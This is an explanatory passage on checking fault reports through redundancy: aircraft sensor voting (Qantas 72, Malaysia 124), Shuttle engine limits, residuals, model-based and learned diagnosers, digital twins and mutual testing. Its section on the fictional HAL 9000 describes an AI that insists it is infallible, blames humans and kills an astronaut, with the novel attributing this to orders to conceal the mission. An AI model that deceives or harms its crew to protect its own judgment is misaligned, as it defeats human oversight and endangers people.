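The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. It is normally 2 to 3 degrees when an A330 is cruising. If it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when they compute a dangerously high value.

For most measurements, these computers used the median of the three units. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with several protections:

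- The computers limited how fast the average could change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2 without limiting its change or comparing it with the median. This was safe if a bad sensor had either recovered by then or stayed wrong long enough to be out of use. It failed if a short spike ended and a second one was present at the moment the 1.2 seconds ran out. The ATSB describes a simulation of this sequence by Airbus that reproduced the first dive:

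| Time after the first spike began | Reading from sensor 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 second | back to 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° again | 26°, the unchecked average |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | back to 2.3° | falling slowly from 26° |

The rate-of-change limit, meant to soften false jumps, now slowed the return to the correct value. A plain median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout, because sensors 2 and 3 were working. The filter protected the aircraft against two sensors that were wrong together, but it could let a single bad sensor affect the output.

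At 12:42:27, the elevators moved 10 degrees and the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the false value kept his input from taking effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it recovered, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed at 12:45:08. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, at 13:32.

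The dives set off further false reports. Each flight computer has two channels that do the same calculations, but they sampled the spikes at slightly different times and got different answers. The computers reported these mismatches as faults of their own, although later tests found no physical fault that could explain them. The crew followed the displayed instructions and reset flight computer 3. Maintenance staff in Sydney later suggested by satellite phone that the crew switch that computer off. The crew did so at 13:20, but the warnings continued. The staff had noticed that unit 1 was common to the fault messages, but conflicting messages about the elevators made the problem harder to diagnose.

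Airbus first issued a procedure for shutting down a unit that behaved this way. A crew used it on 27 December 2008, when a different unit of the same model failed in a similar way on another Qantas A330. They switched off the unit's air data half 28 seconds after the trouble began, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later redesigned the angle-of-attack calculation so that this sequence of spikes should no longer cause a dive. Northrop Grumman, which makes the unit, improved its self-test to better detect errors in the data it sends.

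The ATSB found only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours on which the filter's weakness had affected the path of an A330 or its sister model, the A340. That was within the rate that the certification rules allowed for an event this serious, so the original design wasn't careless by the standards of aviation. But ordinary testing was unlikely to find such a rare problem, and neither the peer reviews nor the simulations done in the early 1990s found it.

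### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

Nothing had excluded the bad air data from the calculation on Qantas 72. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the system on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 had excluded a bad sensor four years before the flight but later started using its data again.

The aircraft was a Boeing 777, which had one main air data inertial reference unit with spare parts inside it, rather than three separate units. These parts included six accelerometers, which measure changes in speed and direction. The unit's software was supposed to ignore any that had failed. Airlines could therefore postpone repairs, because the unit could meet its requirements with a part not working.

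Accelerometer 5 failed on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one could still produce high values. The unit stopped using it and logged a maintenance message. No message appeared in the cockpit, and the rules did not require the airline to replace the unit, so it stayed in service.

The failure remained in the maintenance computer's memory, but the unit's software didn't check that memory when it started up. Each time someone switched the aircraft's electrical power off and on, the software lost the information that accelerometer 5 was bad. Every version of the software had this error. In an early version, -03, other functions happened to suppress its effects. Version -04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier and exposed the error again. Later versions could also reinstate a part after a passing fault, which is useful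 when the part has recovered.

In the meantime, a processor also failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Neither failure produced a new kind of message, because the existing message covered any first failure within a group of similar parts. A technician reading the log would have seen the same code whether one part or three had failed.

On 1 August 2005, the aircraft was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur when accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded number 6 but brought number 5 back into the flight control calculations in the same step. At 17:03:11, as the aircraft passed 36,571 feet, the recorded vertical acceleration changed within a fraction of a second from the normal value of about 1 g to −2.3 g. The unit marked the false accelerations as valid.

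With the autopilot engaged, the nose rose to about 18 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft climbed to 41,480 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilots' controls as a warning. The speed display showed the aircraft near its maximum speed and near a stall at the same time. The crew disconnected the autopilot and descended, but when they engaged it again, the aircraft pitched up and climbed another 2,000 feet. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed.

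The unit's position and ground speed stayed correct, even though it calculates them from acceleration too. The ATSB concluded that the unit had correct acceleration data throughout, and that the mistake arose when it prepared the output for flight control. Comparing the unit's navigation figures with its flight-control figures could therefore have revealed the problem.

The 777's flight computer compared some of the main unit's values with those from a separate backup unit and used a middle value, which made the first pitch-up less violent. Boeing had included this function in case the main unit produced false outputs. Later analysis and tests suggested that such outputs were impossible and the function unnecessary, but Boeing left it in.

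The upset required one accelerometer to fail and give high values, a restart, and a second accelerometer to fail while the first was still giving high values. The certification tests had never combined these events. The manufacturer found four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed with no reported false output. None of those accelerometers had failed high in the same way, so the four cases had not triggered the error and were not evidence that it was absent.

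On 29 August 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered operators of the 777 to go back to software version -03. The manufacturer then wrote version -08, which removed the error, and Boeing offered it to operators that November. This time the tests included making several internal parts fail, restarting the unit and checking all its outputs. Boeing also advised airlines not to fly with the backup unit out of order, which the rules had allowed.

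### Keeping a failed channel out

Redundancy can make a failure hard to notice, a problem called failure masking. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, examines the Malaysia Airlines flight as an example. Masking can also hide faults from the people who maintain the equipment. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had apparently failed in the same way on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006, without causing a dive. A ground test found nothing wrong, and the unit returned to service in the same position. The ATSB notes that Qantas's history of each unit left out reported faults that hadn't led to the unit's removal, and that the airline's procedures were consistent with general industry practice.

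A vote therefore needs reliable validity flags and a record of failed channels that survives a restart. The flags can't be the only evidence, because unit 1 on the A330 and the 777's main unit both marked false data as valid. The receiving computer should compare the values whatever the flag indicates, including when it resumes using a sensor. The software has to read the record before it uses a failed sensor again.

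Permanently excluding a sensor after one glitch would be too strict, because it could exclude good sensors and leave the aircraft with too few. Counting the glitches is a possible compromise. On Qantas 72, almost two minutes passed between the first recorded angle-of-attack spike and the first dive, but the filter treated each spike as an isolated event. A running count could have excluded the unit even though no spike lasted a full second. The count should also carry over from one flight to the next until the unit is repaired or replaced. Passing a test is weak grounds for clearing a unit, since the Qantas unit passed in 2006 and again after the accident.

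## Checking a report against physics and other measurements

Extra vibration sensors can't show whether a worn bearing or a loose bolt is shaking pump 2, but the operator can look for an effect that only one of them would have. A badly worn bearing turns with more friction, so the motor needs more power to move the same amount of coolant, while a loose bolt doesn't change how much power it needs.

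Suppose the pump moves 10 litres per second against a pressure of 3 bar, which takes 3 kilowatts. If 60% of the motor's electrical power becomes useful work, the motor should draw 5 kilowatts. The residual is the measured power minus this prediction. A residual of 0.6 kilowatts would support the report of a failing bearing, although a rubbing impeller could also cause it. A residual of zero would be only weak evidence against the report, because a small pit in the bearing adds too little friction to show up on a power meter.

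Engineers call this kind of check analytical redundancy. It compares one measurement with others through a known physical relation, so it needs no duplicate sensor. Duplicate sensors can also share a manufacturing defect, which is unlikely for a power meter and a vibration sensor.

### Three residuals for one tank

When there are several residuals, the pattern of disturbed ones can help identify the faulty part. Suppose pump 2 fills an open tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, and the coolant drains through a pipe at the bottom. One meter measures the inflow, another the outflow, and a sensor measures the level. A diagnoser reports that the tank is leaking.

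Two physical relations apply. Coolant that enters the tank and doesn't leave must raise the level, and with this floor area a rise of 1 millimetre per second means that the tank is storing 2 litres per second. Deeper coolant also drains faster. For this pipe, the outflow in litres per second is 10 times the square root of the level in metres. Each relation gives a residual, and adding the two gives a third that doesn't use the outflow meter:

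- r₁ = inflow − outflow − rate of storage
- r₂ = outflow − 10√level
- r₃ = inflow − 10√level − rate of storage

Both meters read 10 litres per second, and the level is 1 metre but falling by 1 millimetre per second. The rate of storage is therefore −2, which makes r₁ = 2, r₂ = 0 and r₃ = 2. A fault signature table lists which fault disturbs which residual:

| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
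| Leak in the tank wall | yes | no | yes |
| Inflow meter reads wrong | yes | no | yes |
| Outflow meter reads wrong | yes | yes | no |
| Level sensor reads a fixed amount too high | no | yes | yes |
| Partly blocked drain pipe | no | yes | yes |

If only one thing is wrong, the residuals rule out the last three faults. But the leak and the faulty inflow meter have identical rows. Coolant could be entering at 10 litres per second and leaking at 2, or entering at 8 with the inflow meter reading 2 too high. All three instruments would show the same values in both cases, so no calculation from those values can separate them. Readings over a longer period might, because a leak slows as the level falls, while a fixed meter error stays the same. A negative r₁ would also have ruled out a leak, since a leak can't add coolant.

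Noise limits how small a fault the residuals can reveal. If each level reading has random noise of 1 millimetre, the rate calculated from two readings a second apart is typically wrong by 1.4 millimetres per second, equivalent to 2.8 litres per second, which is more than the leak. Comparing readings a minute apart reduces the error to about 0.05 litres per second, but the operator has to wait a minute.

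A false alarm in one residual can also spoil the diagnosis. If noise pushes r₂ over its limit during a real leak, all three residuals are disturbed, and no single fault in the table fits. The operator would look for two faults or dismiss the leak. A residual that fails to react does less harm, provided that the diagnoser doesn't rule out faults because of the missing alarm. If only r₃ reacts, four faults remain possible, including the leak. Consistency-based diagnosis works this way, rejecting an explanation only when an alarm contradicts it.

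### The Space Shuttle's sensor failures

On 29 July 1985, two failed temperature sensors caused a healthy engine to shut down on the Space Shuttle Challenger as it climbed to orbit on flight STS-51-F. Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had a high-pressure fuel pump driven by a turbine. An overheating turbine could make the engine explode, so a computer on the engine, called the controller, shut the engine down if the gas leaving the turbine exceeded a temperature limit called the redline.

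Accounts differ on how many sensors each engine had. *Limits to inhibit* (1985), an article in the Johnson Space Center's newsletter, gives two, while the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* gives four. Howell's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle* (1987), a NASA technical paper, shows that each engine had two sensors in its fuel turbine and two in its oxidizer turbine. The newsletter counted only the fuel turbine pair, labelled A and B, which were the ones involved in the shutdown.

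Each sensor was a thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature, so a damaged wire could give the same reading as a hot turbine. According to Howell, the controller guarded against this by treating any reading above 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 1,340°C) as impossible and ignoring that sensor from then on. A reading between the redline and 2,900 counted as a vote to shut down. One vote wasn't enough while both sensors were in use, but after the controller had rejected one sensor, the other could shut down the engine alone.

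NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the times. On engine 1, sensor A showed the first signs of failure 120 seconds after lift-off and began to drift. Sensor B failed at 221 seconds, and the controller rejected it. At 343 seconds, sensor A's reading crossed the redline. The reading was wrong but still plausible, so the controller shut down the engine.

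A confirmation time could not have prevented this. Howell writes that a reading had to stay above the redline for at least 40 milliseconds, while the newsletter describes three samples in a row, one per second. Either rule would filter out a brief spike, but sensor A had been drifting for nearly four minutes. Blaming the turbine for a sensor fault was a case of wrong isolation.

Other measurements contradicted sensor A. A pump in trouble needs more power, and the controller would supply it by opening a valve to let in more oxidizer, but the valve hadn't moved. The engine's discharge pressures, which both the controller and the ground were monitoring, were also normal. *Critical Item List* (Clark, 1986) describes what happens in a later version of the pump. If the pump loses output, the controller increases the oxidizer flow to the burner that drives the turbine, and the turbine gets hotter.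 Because the controller responds to the pump's output, a false temperature reading would not move the valve, so the valve's position was useful evidence about whether the temperature sensor was right.

### The call to inhibit the limits

When engine 1 stopped, the system automatically disabled the temperature limits on the other two engines, in case more sensors failed. Two engines could still take Challenger to a lower orbit than planned, and the crew burned about 1,900 kilograms of propellant to lighten the vehicle. Seven minutes into the flight, Challenger was fast enough to reach a runway in Europe on one engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller who monitored the engines, then had the crew enable the limits again. The crew could now survive losing another engine, so it made sense to restore the protection against real overheating.

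About a minute later, Challenger passed the point where it could lose another engine, land across the Atlantic and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Almost immediately, at 493 seconds, sensor B on engine 3 drifted over the redline, and three seconds later it gave an impossible reading. That left only sensor A on that engine, which was reading close to the redline, according to NASA's newsletter. If sensor A's reading crossed the redline, the controller would shut down a second engine.

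Howard called "limits to inhibit", the instruction to disable the automatic shutdown, and mission control passed it to the crew within seconds. The other measurements from engine 3 looked good, and three of the six fuel-turbine sensors on the Shuttle had already failed, so a fourth bad sensor was a likely explanation. If she was wrong, the engine could explode, but leaving the automatic shutdown on risked losing an engine that the crew needed to reach orbit. The remaining engines ran until their planned cutoff, and the mission lasted a day longer than planned.

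Tom Holloway, who headed the Flight Director Office, thought it might not be correct to say that Howard had saved the Shuttle. He said her call could have saved it, but it was very hard to know whether the last sensor would have shut down engine 3. NASA's mission report, published the following month, supports his caution. Sensor A on engine 3 stayed within its limits, so the engine would probably have kept running even without her call, though Howard could not have known that at the time.

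### How often the engine limits would be wrong

Howell later calculated how often this voting rule would shut down a healthy engine. He counted 26 failures among the older Model 71 sensors. In 22, the reading jumped straight to an impossible value, and in the other four it first passed through the plausible range. He estimated a false shutdown on about one flight in 880 with these sensors and one in 6,100 with the newer Model 81. Flying without the limits would be far worse, because a fuel turbine would overheat undetected on about one flight in 30. In Howell's model, 97% of the shutdowns with the old sensors would be correct.

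That figure assumes that one sensor's failure doesn't make another more likely. At Howell's average failure rates, three or more of the six sensors should fail on only about one flight in 450, but three or more failed on the Shuttle's nineteenth flight. One flight can't prove that the failures had a common cause, but there was a plausible one. According to the Los Angeles Times, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, had found that the heat used to join parts when making the sensors weakened their platinum wire. If some batches were worse than others, two sensors from a bad batch would fail together more often than Howell calculated.

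Requiring the valve or the pressures to confirm the temperature would have prevented the false shutdown on STS-51-F, but it could also block a true warning. A local fault can do serious damage before it affects measurements of the whole engine. NASA's *SSME 0523 Test 902-772 Major Mishap* describes a later ground test in which engineers measured the fuel turbine's temperature in four places. Two of the readings rose abnormally 2.7 seconds into the start, while the other two, and the rest of the engine's measurements, still looked normal. The high readings were correct. The temperature limit stopped the engine at 5.2 seconds, and inspectors found heat damage in the turbine. They also found tape contaminating the burner's fuel passages, which presumably made the gas hotter in some places than in others.

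### Model-based diagnosis

Howard had only seconds to compare a few measurements. A model-based reasoner automates this comparison for a whole machine. Chung, Nikora and colleagues, in *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Techniques*, note that such a reasoner checks its model against commands as well as sensor readings. Commands matter because the same reading can be normal after one command and a sign of a fault after another. For example, the tank's operator should expect zero outflow after closing the drain valve.

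One of the best-known examples is Livingstone, a NASA program that flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999 as part of the Remote Agent experiment. Its simple models listed each component's possible modes, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck closed" for a valve, with rough rules for what happens in each. The program searched for the most probable combination of modes that fitted the commands and the readings.

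In the tank, for example, the operator might command the drain valve to open, and then the outflow meter reads zero and the level reading rises. A stuck valve would explain both readings, and so would two faulty sensors. If a valve sticks in one case in 1,000 and each sensor fails in one case in 500, the chance of both sensors failing independently is one in 250,000, so the stuck valve is 250 times as likely. But if damage to a cable that carries both signals could produce the same readings, and this happens in one case in 2,000, the stuck valve is only twice as likely as the damaged cable. A diagnoser whose model omits the cable would still report a stuck valve with high confidence.

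A newer system, MONSID, uses numerical equations. Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio, in *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, applied it to the unit that pointed ASTERIA, a small NASA satellite. Their equations let the program calculate each component's outputs from its inputs, and its inputs from its outputs. When values that should match differ by more than a set tolerance, MONSID records an inconsistency. It reports a fault only after recording enough inconsistencies in its most recent checks.

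This kind of model can distinguish a faulty reaction wheel from a faulty tachometer, the sensor that measures the wheel's speed. When a wheel really speeds up, the satellite turns the other way, which its other sensors can measure. If the tachometer shows a change but the satellite doesn't turn, the tachometer is more likely to be the faulty part. In ASTERIA's recorded data, Mackey and colleagues found brief, harmless faults that nobody had known about. These included tachometer noise and errors, and moments when the camera used to navigate by the stars had followed false targets.

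MONSID never ran on ASTERIA in space because the satellite was lost before the planned test. The team instead used recorded flight data and a copy of the system on the ground. They argue that MONSID is faster and more detailed than Remote Agent's diagnoser, but they give no rate of false diagnoses, and Kolcio works for the company that developed MONSID. Chung and colleagues say engineers should measure the false-positive and false-negative rates of such systems, and they designed experiments to do so, but they don't give figures either.

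MONSID's tolerances largely determine how many false alarms it raises, and experts usually set them by hand. In *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection*, Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues set them automatically. They ran MONSID on a test bed that imitates a spacecraft, removed the outliers from the residuals of one run, and based the tolerances on what remained. They report that MONSID detected faults better with these tolerances than with the ones experts had chosen. However, the study had only 29 runs, 14 of them without faults. Even if none of those 14 runs had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19% per run, at 95% confidence.

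### Learning the predictions from data

Writing the equations takes time and expert knowledge. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues train neural networks to make the predictions instead, but still use the structure of the physical equations to choose which measurements each network receives. Each residual should therefore react only to certain faults, as in the signature table. The networks learn only from fault-free data.

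A network can be badly wrong about conditions that were missing from its training data. To detect this, Mohammadi and colleagues train several networks for each residual. Each network predicts a value, μ, and the variance of the noise around it, σ². They then combine the predictions:

total variance = average of σ² + average of (μ − mean of all μ)²

The average of σ² estimates the ordinary noise. The other term measures how much the networks disagree. If three networks predict an outflow of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 litres per second, the operating conditions are probably familiar. If they predict 7, 10 and 13, the conditions are probably new to them, and the average of 10 deserves little trust. The diagnoser applies these rules:

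- If the disagreement is too large, it ignores the residual and gives an "out of range" warning.
- If the disagreement is small and the residual exceeds 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation, it reports a fault.
- If the disagreement and the residual are both small, it draws no conclusion.

The factor of 2.576 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% if the noise follows a bell curve. The limit is this factor times the predicted standard deviation, so it widens when the networks predict more noise, for example during a start-up.

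Mohammadi and colleagues compared this method with a fixed limit that gave 1% false alarms on the training data and had no check for unfamiliar conditions. They tested both on a simulated pair of water tanks, on the system that injects urea into a lorry's exhaust to reduce pollution (the aftertreatment system), and on the air supply of a petrol engine. For the aftertreatment system, they produced real faults in a workshop by replacing parts with partly clogged ones. The table shows the share of measurements at which each method raised a false alarm or missed a fault:

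| System | False alarms: fixed limit | False alarms: new method | Missed faults: fixed limit | Missed faults: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14% | 17% |
| Exhaust aftertreatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 37% | 51% |
| Engine air supply | 2.5% | 0.5% | 35% | 38% |

A false-alarm rate set on training data may not hold on new data. The fixed limit was set for a 1% rate but gave 15% on new data from the aftertreatment system. The new method cut false alarms by more than two thirds on all three systems, which made its reports stronger evidence of a fault. On the aftertreatment system, an alarm from the fixed limit multiplies the odds of a fault by about 4, and an alarm from the new method multiplies them by about 13. However, the new method missed about half of the faulty measurements there, up from 37% with the fixed limit.

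The adjustable limit accounted for nearly all of the reduction in false alarms on healthy equipment. With that limit but without the out-of-range check, the false-alarm rate for the tanks was still 1.2%. The out-of-range check mainly reduced wrong isolation. In the tanks, it cut the rate at which residuals reacted to faults that shouldn't affect them from 9.1% to 2.2%. But it also suppressed many correct reactions, because a real fault can create conditions that were not in the networks' training data.

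One residual for the tanks kept reacting to a blockage that should not have affected it. Mohammadi and colleagues think its network had learned a correlation between signals instead of the physical relation. A signature table derived from the equations can therefore be wrong for the trained network. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest also training each residual's network on data from faults that shouldn't affect that residual, so that the network predicts correctly when those faults occur.

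### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of physical equipment that engineers keep updated with the equipment's measurements. To check a fault report, operators compare the twin's predictions with measured values, as with the tank, but perhaps for hundreds of sensors at once. More residuals can distinguish more faults, but they also make false alarms more likely. With 500 independent residuals, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at least one will give a false alarm in 39% of checks.

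A diagnoser may report normal equipment as faulty if its model of normal behaviour is wrong, as Pesola and colleagues warn for spacecraft. If the tank's drain pipe is slightly rougher than the twin assumes, the true outflow might be 9.5√level instead of 10√level. At a level of 1 metre, r₂ is then always −0.5 litres per second, which looks like a partial blockage. Widening the tolerance to 0.7 would stop the false reports, but it would also hide an outflow meter that reads 1 litre per second too high, because r₂ would then be only +0.5.

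Correcting the coefficient to 9.5 would be better, but the right value changes as the equipment wears. If limescale gradually narrows the pipe, a twin that omits this will eventually report a fault even while the pipe still drains well enough. Pesola and colleagues note that experts often reset alarm limits several times during a space mission as components degrade. Software could instead re-estimate the coefficient every week. But suppose the coefficient falls from 9.5 to 7 over a year. Each weekly change is tiny, so the residual stays near zero and the twin reports no fault, even though a real blockage has raised the level from 1.1 to 2.0 metres at an inflow of 10 litres per second. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the original coefficient and setting an alarm for when the new one moves too far from it.

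A twin can also hide a sensor fault if it uses that sensor's data to correct itself. MONSID had a similar problem. Its model of ASTERIA didn't match how the satellite's electromagnets interacted with the Earth's magnetic field, so Mackey and colleagues replaced a predicted value with data from the onboard magnetometer. This fixed the mismatch, but a magnetometer fault could then affect both the prediction and the measurement.

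In the tank, the twin might predict the level from the two flow meters and then, every minute, move its estimate 20% of the way towards the level sensor's reading. If the sensor drifts upwards by 1 millimetre per minute, the residual grows until each 20% correction cancels a minute's drift, which happens at 5 millimetres. After five hours the sensor is wrong by 300 millimetres, but the residual has never crossed an alarm limit of 20 millimetres. A sudden error of 100 millimetres would set off the alarm, but the residual would fall below the limit again after eight minutes.

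With the correction turned off, however, an error of just 0.1 litres per second in one flow meter makes the predicted level drift by 180 millimetres per hour, and the operator may blame a level sensor that is working correctly. A safer check calculates the level from the outflow alone, using the drain relation. Errors don't accumulate, and a 1% error in the outflow changes the predicted level by only about 2%. This check would easily detect a level sensor that is wrong by 300 millimetres. But a partly blocked drain has the same row in the signature table as a faulty level sensor, so the operator would still need to measure the depth with a dipstick.

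## Asking a second copy of the same system

A dipstick gives the operator new information about the tank, but a second copy of the diagnoser may not, because it has the same design, program and training as the original. A software diagnoser is easy to copy, and two matching diagnoses look more convincing than one, but how much the match adds depends on which mistakes both copies would make.

### The AE-35 unit

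The best-known case is fictional. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship travelling to Jupiter. Filmsite's *2001*, a synopsis that quotes much of the dialogue, gives the details. HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna system that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, will fail completely within 72 hours. The unit still works, and HAL expects it to stay within its limits until then. The astronaut Dave Bowman replaces it with a spare, tests the original and finds nothing wrong. Mission Control then says HAL is wrong, based on results from a "twin 9000 computer" on Earth, but adds that it is sceptical of this finding and is still checking it.

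HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error and says that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake. It has already suggested putting the unit back and letting it fail. The crew agree, but HAL kills Frank Poole, the astronaut who goes out to reinstall the unit, so the film never shows whether it would have failed.

Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year differs in some details. According to LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide, Bowman suggests that HAL's fault predictor could be wrong, while Poole thinks the test equipment is more likely to be faulty. Mission Control confirms that the unit is sound. In a draft of the screenplay, *2001 A Space Odyssey* (1965), Poole tests the unit four times, even at 100% overload. HAL then predicts that the replacement will fail too, and suggests a flaw in how the units were assembled.

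Bowman's test is weaker evidence than it looks, because HAL predicted a failure in a unit that still worked, and a test that shows only that the unit works now doesn't contradict that prediction. Suppose a failure is 90% likely given HAL's report, and the test passes 99% of sound units. If the test also detects 60% of units that are about to fail, a pass lowers the probability of failure only to 78%. If it detects 99% of them, a pass lowers the probability to 8%. Poole's four tests in the draft aren't independent, because equipment that can't detect the fault once will probably miss it every time.

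The twin's answer shows that one of the two computers is wrong about the unit, but not which one. HAL's appeal to the perfect record of the 9000 series doesn't settle this, because the twin shares that record. If both computers had the same data, at least one of them malfunctioned, and the record is no longer perfect. If they had different data, both may have worked properly, and HAL's theory of human error becomes reasonable, since someone may have sent the twin incomplete or incorrect readings.

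The film doesn't make clear which data the twin had. Filmsite says the twin compared the same data, but none of the dialogue Filmsite quotes confirms this. In Shmoop's *2001*, another study guide, Mission Control promises to double-check the data in a simulator before the crew fetch the unit, so Earth probably had at least some of HAL's readings. If the twin also knew that the unit had passed Bowman's test, its verdict may simply have followed from that result, and the crew would be wrong to treat the test and the verdict as separate evidence against HAL.

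Agreement from the twin would not have proved HAL right either. In the 1965 draft, Mission Control mentions that other 9000 computers have made obsessive errors about a single detail, so a twin might well share the tendency. The novel instead attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its orders to hide the mission's purpose and its basic task of reporting accurately. A computer on Earth without those orders could run the same program and avoid the mistake.

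### Same data or different data

The four possible results support different conclusions:

| | The copies agree | The copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | A random computing fault is unlikely, but both may share a design or training error | At least one copy has a hardware fault, corrupted memory or different settings |
| Different data | Noise and a bad sensor are also less likely, but both may still share an error | A copy or a sensor may be broken, or everything may be working as designed |

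The upper row applies to a deterministic diagnoser, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, settings and stored data. If two copies of such a diagnoser give different answers for the same recording from pump 2, the copies must differ. A memory fault may have flipped a bit in one of them, or a technician may have installed an older version. Comparing each copy's files with a clean original may show which one has changed.

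Aerospace engineers build this comparison into hardware. In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same calculation, and the pair sends no output unless the results match. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, a NASA guide (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), gives 10⁻¹² per hour as an example of the accepted rate at which such a pair sends undetectably wrong data. The disadvantage is that a failure in either processor stops the pair's output. The guide deals mainly with physical faults, and a programming error in both processors would produce matching wrong results.

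Exact matching can be too strict for neural networks. Two healthy copies on different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. One copy might then calculate 6.4999 and the other 6.5001, on opposite sides of an alarm limit of 6.5. Comparing the scores as well as the verdicts would show that this disagreement is trivial.

Design and training errors usually matter more than random computing faults. In the earlier example of 100,000 checks, the diagnoser gave 95 true reports and 999 false ones. Suppose random computing faults caused 10 of the false reports, and its design or training caused the other 989. A twin with the same data would reject the 10 and repeat the 989. This would raise the predictive value from 8.7% to 8.8%, whereas a check with independent errors raised it to 90%.

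The second copy can catch more false reports if it is given a new recording. Suppose instead that noise caused 500 of the false reports, and the other 499 came from a harmless kind of vibration that was missing from the training data. With new recordings, the second copy would repeat about 5 of the 500 and all of the 499, and it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true reports. The predictive value of a confirmed report would then be 15%. The operator would need to retrain the diagnoser or use a differently built system to remove most of the remaining false reports.

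Different histories can also make healthy copies disagree. Suppose each copy learns what is normal from the pump it first monitored, and raises an alarm at 1.5 millimetres per second above that pump's average. One copy learned on a pump that averaged 5.0 and the other on a pump that averaged 6.0, so at a reading of 6.8 the first raises an alarm and the second doesn't. Both calculated correctly, although only one can be right about the bearing. Before looking for a broken copy, the operator should give both the same data and the same learned average and see whether they still disagree.

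### Asking one language model several times

A language model normally chooses each word at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so it can give different diagnoses from the same data. Suppose an operator submits pump 2's readings 20 times in separate conversations and gets "worn bearing" 14 times and "loose bolt" six times. This suggests the model answers "worn bearing" about 70% of the time, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It doesn't mean the bearing has a 70% chance of being worn. More samples would make the estimate of how often the model gives each answer more precise, but they wouldn't add evidence about the pump.

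Taking the most common answer from several samples, a method known as self-consistency, removes some random mistakes, but it also makes the model's usual answer more consistent when that answer is wrong. If only two diagnoses are possible and the model gives the right one 70% of the time, a majority of 21 samples will be right about 97% of the time. The majority will be wrong just as often if the model gives the wrong diagnosis 70% of the time.

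Disagreement among the samples is a warning that the model does not consistently produce one diagnosis. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned a false association may repeat it every time. The operator can also make nearly all the samples agree by using a setting that always selects the most probable word. Rewording the question or listing the readings in a different order is more informative. If the diagnosis changes, it depended on something unrelated to the pump. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, since a model that can read its first diagnosis may generate arguments for it instead of reassessing the fault.

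### How many units can judge one another

Diagnosers can also test each other, for example with stored cases whose answers are known. If unit A reports that unit B is faulty and B reports that A is faulty, the two reports alone don't show which units are faulty, as with two sensors that disagree.

Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem in the 1960s for computers with many processors. Their model makes these assumptions:

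- At most t units are faulty, and no unit fails or recovers during the tests.
- A healthy unit always reports correctly on the units it tests.
- A faulty unit may report anything.
- A trusted observer receives all the reports.

To be certain of identifying every faulty unit, the observer needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each one. For one faulty unit, this means at least three units. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A:

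| Faulty unit | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass or fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass or fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | pass or fail |

No combination of reports fits two rows, so the observer can always identify the faulty unit, which is the one that failed a test run by a unit that itself passed. If all three reports are "fail", at least two units must be faulty, so the assumption of one fault was wrong.

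With only 2t units, t faulty ones could pass each other and fail all the healthy ones. The healthy units would pass each other and fail the faulty ones, so the observer would see two equal groups and couldn't tell which was healthy. Each unit also needs at least t testers because, if only t − 1 others test it, all of them could be faulty, and the observer would have no reliable report on that unit.

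These two conditions aren't always enough. Suppose there are four units, where A and B test only each other, and so do C and D. This arrangement meets both conditions for one fault, but if A and B each report the other as faulty, the tests by C and D can't show which report is true. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) includes a third condition that rules out such arrangements by requiring enough tests between groups of units.

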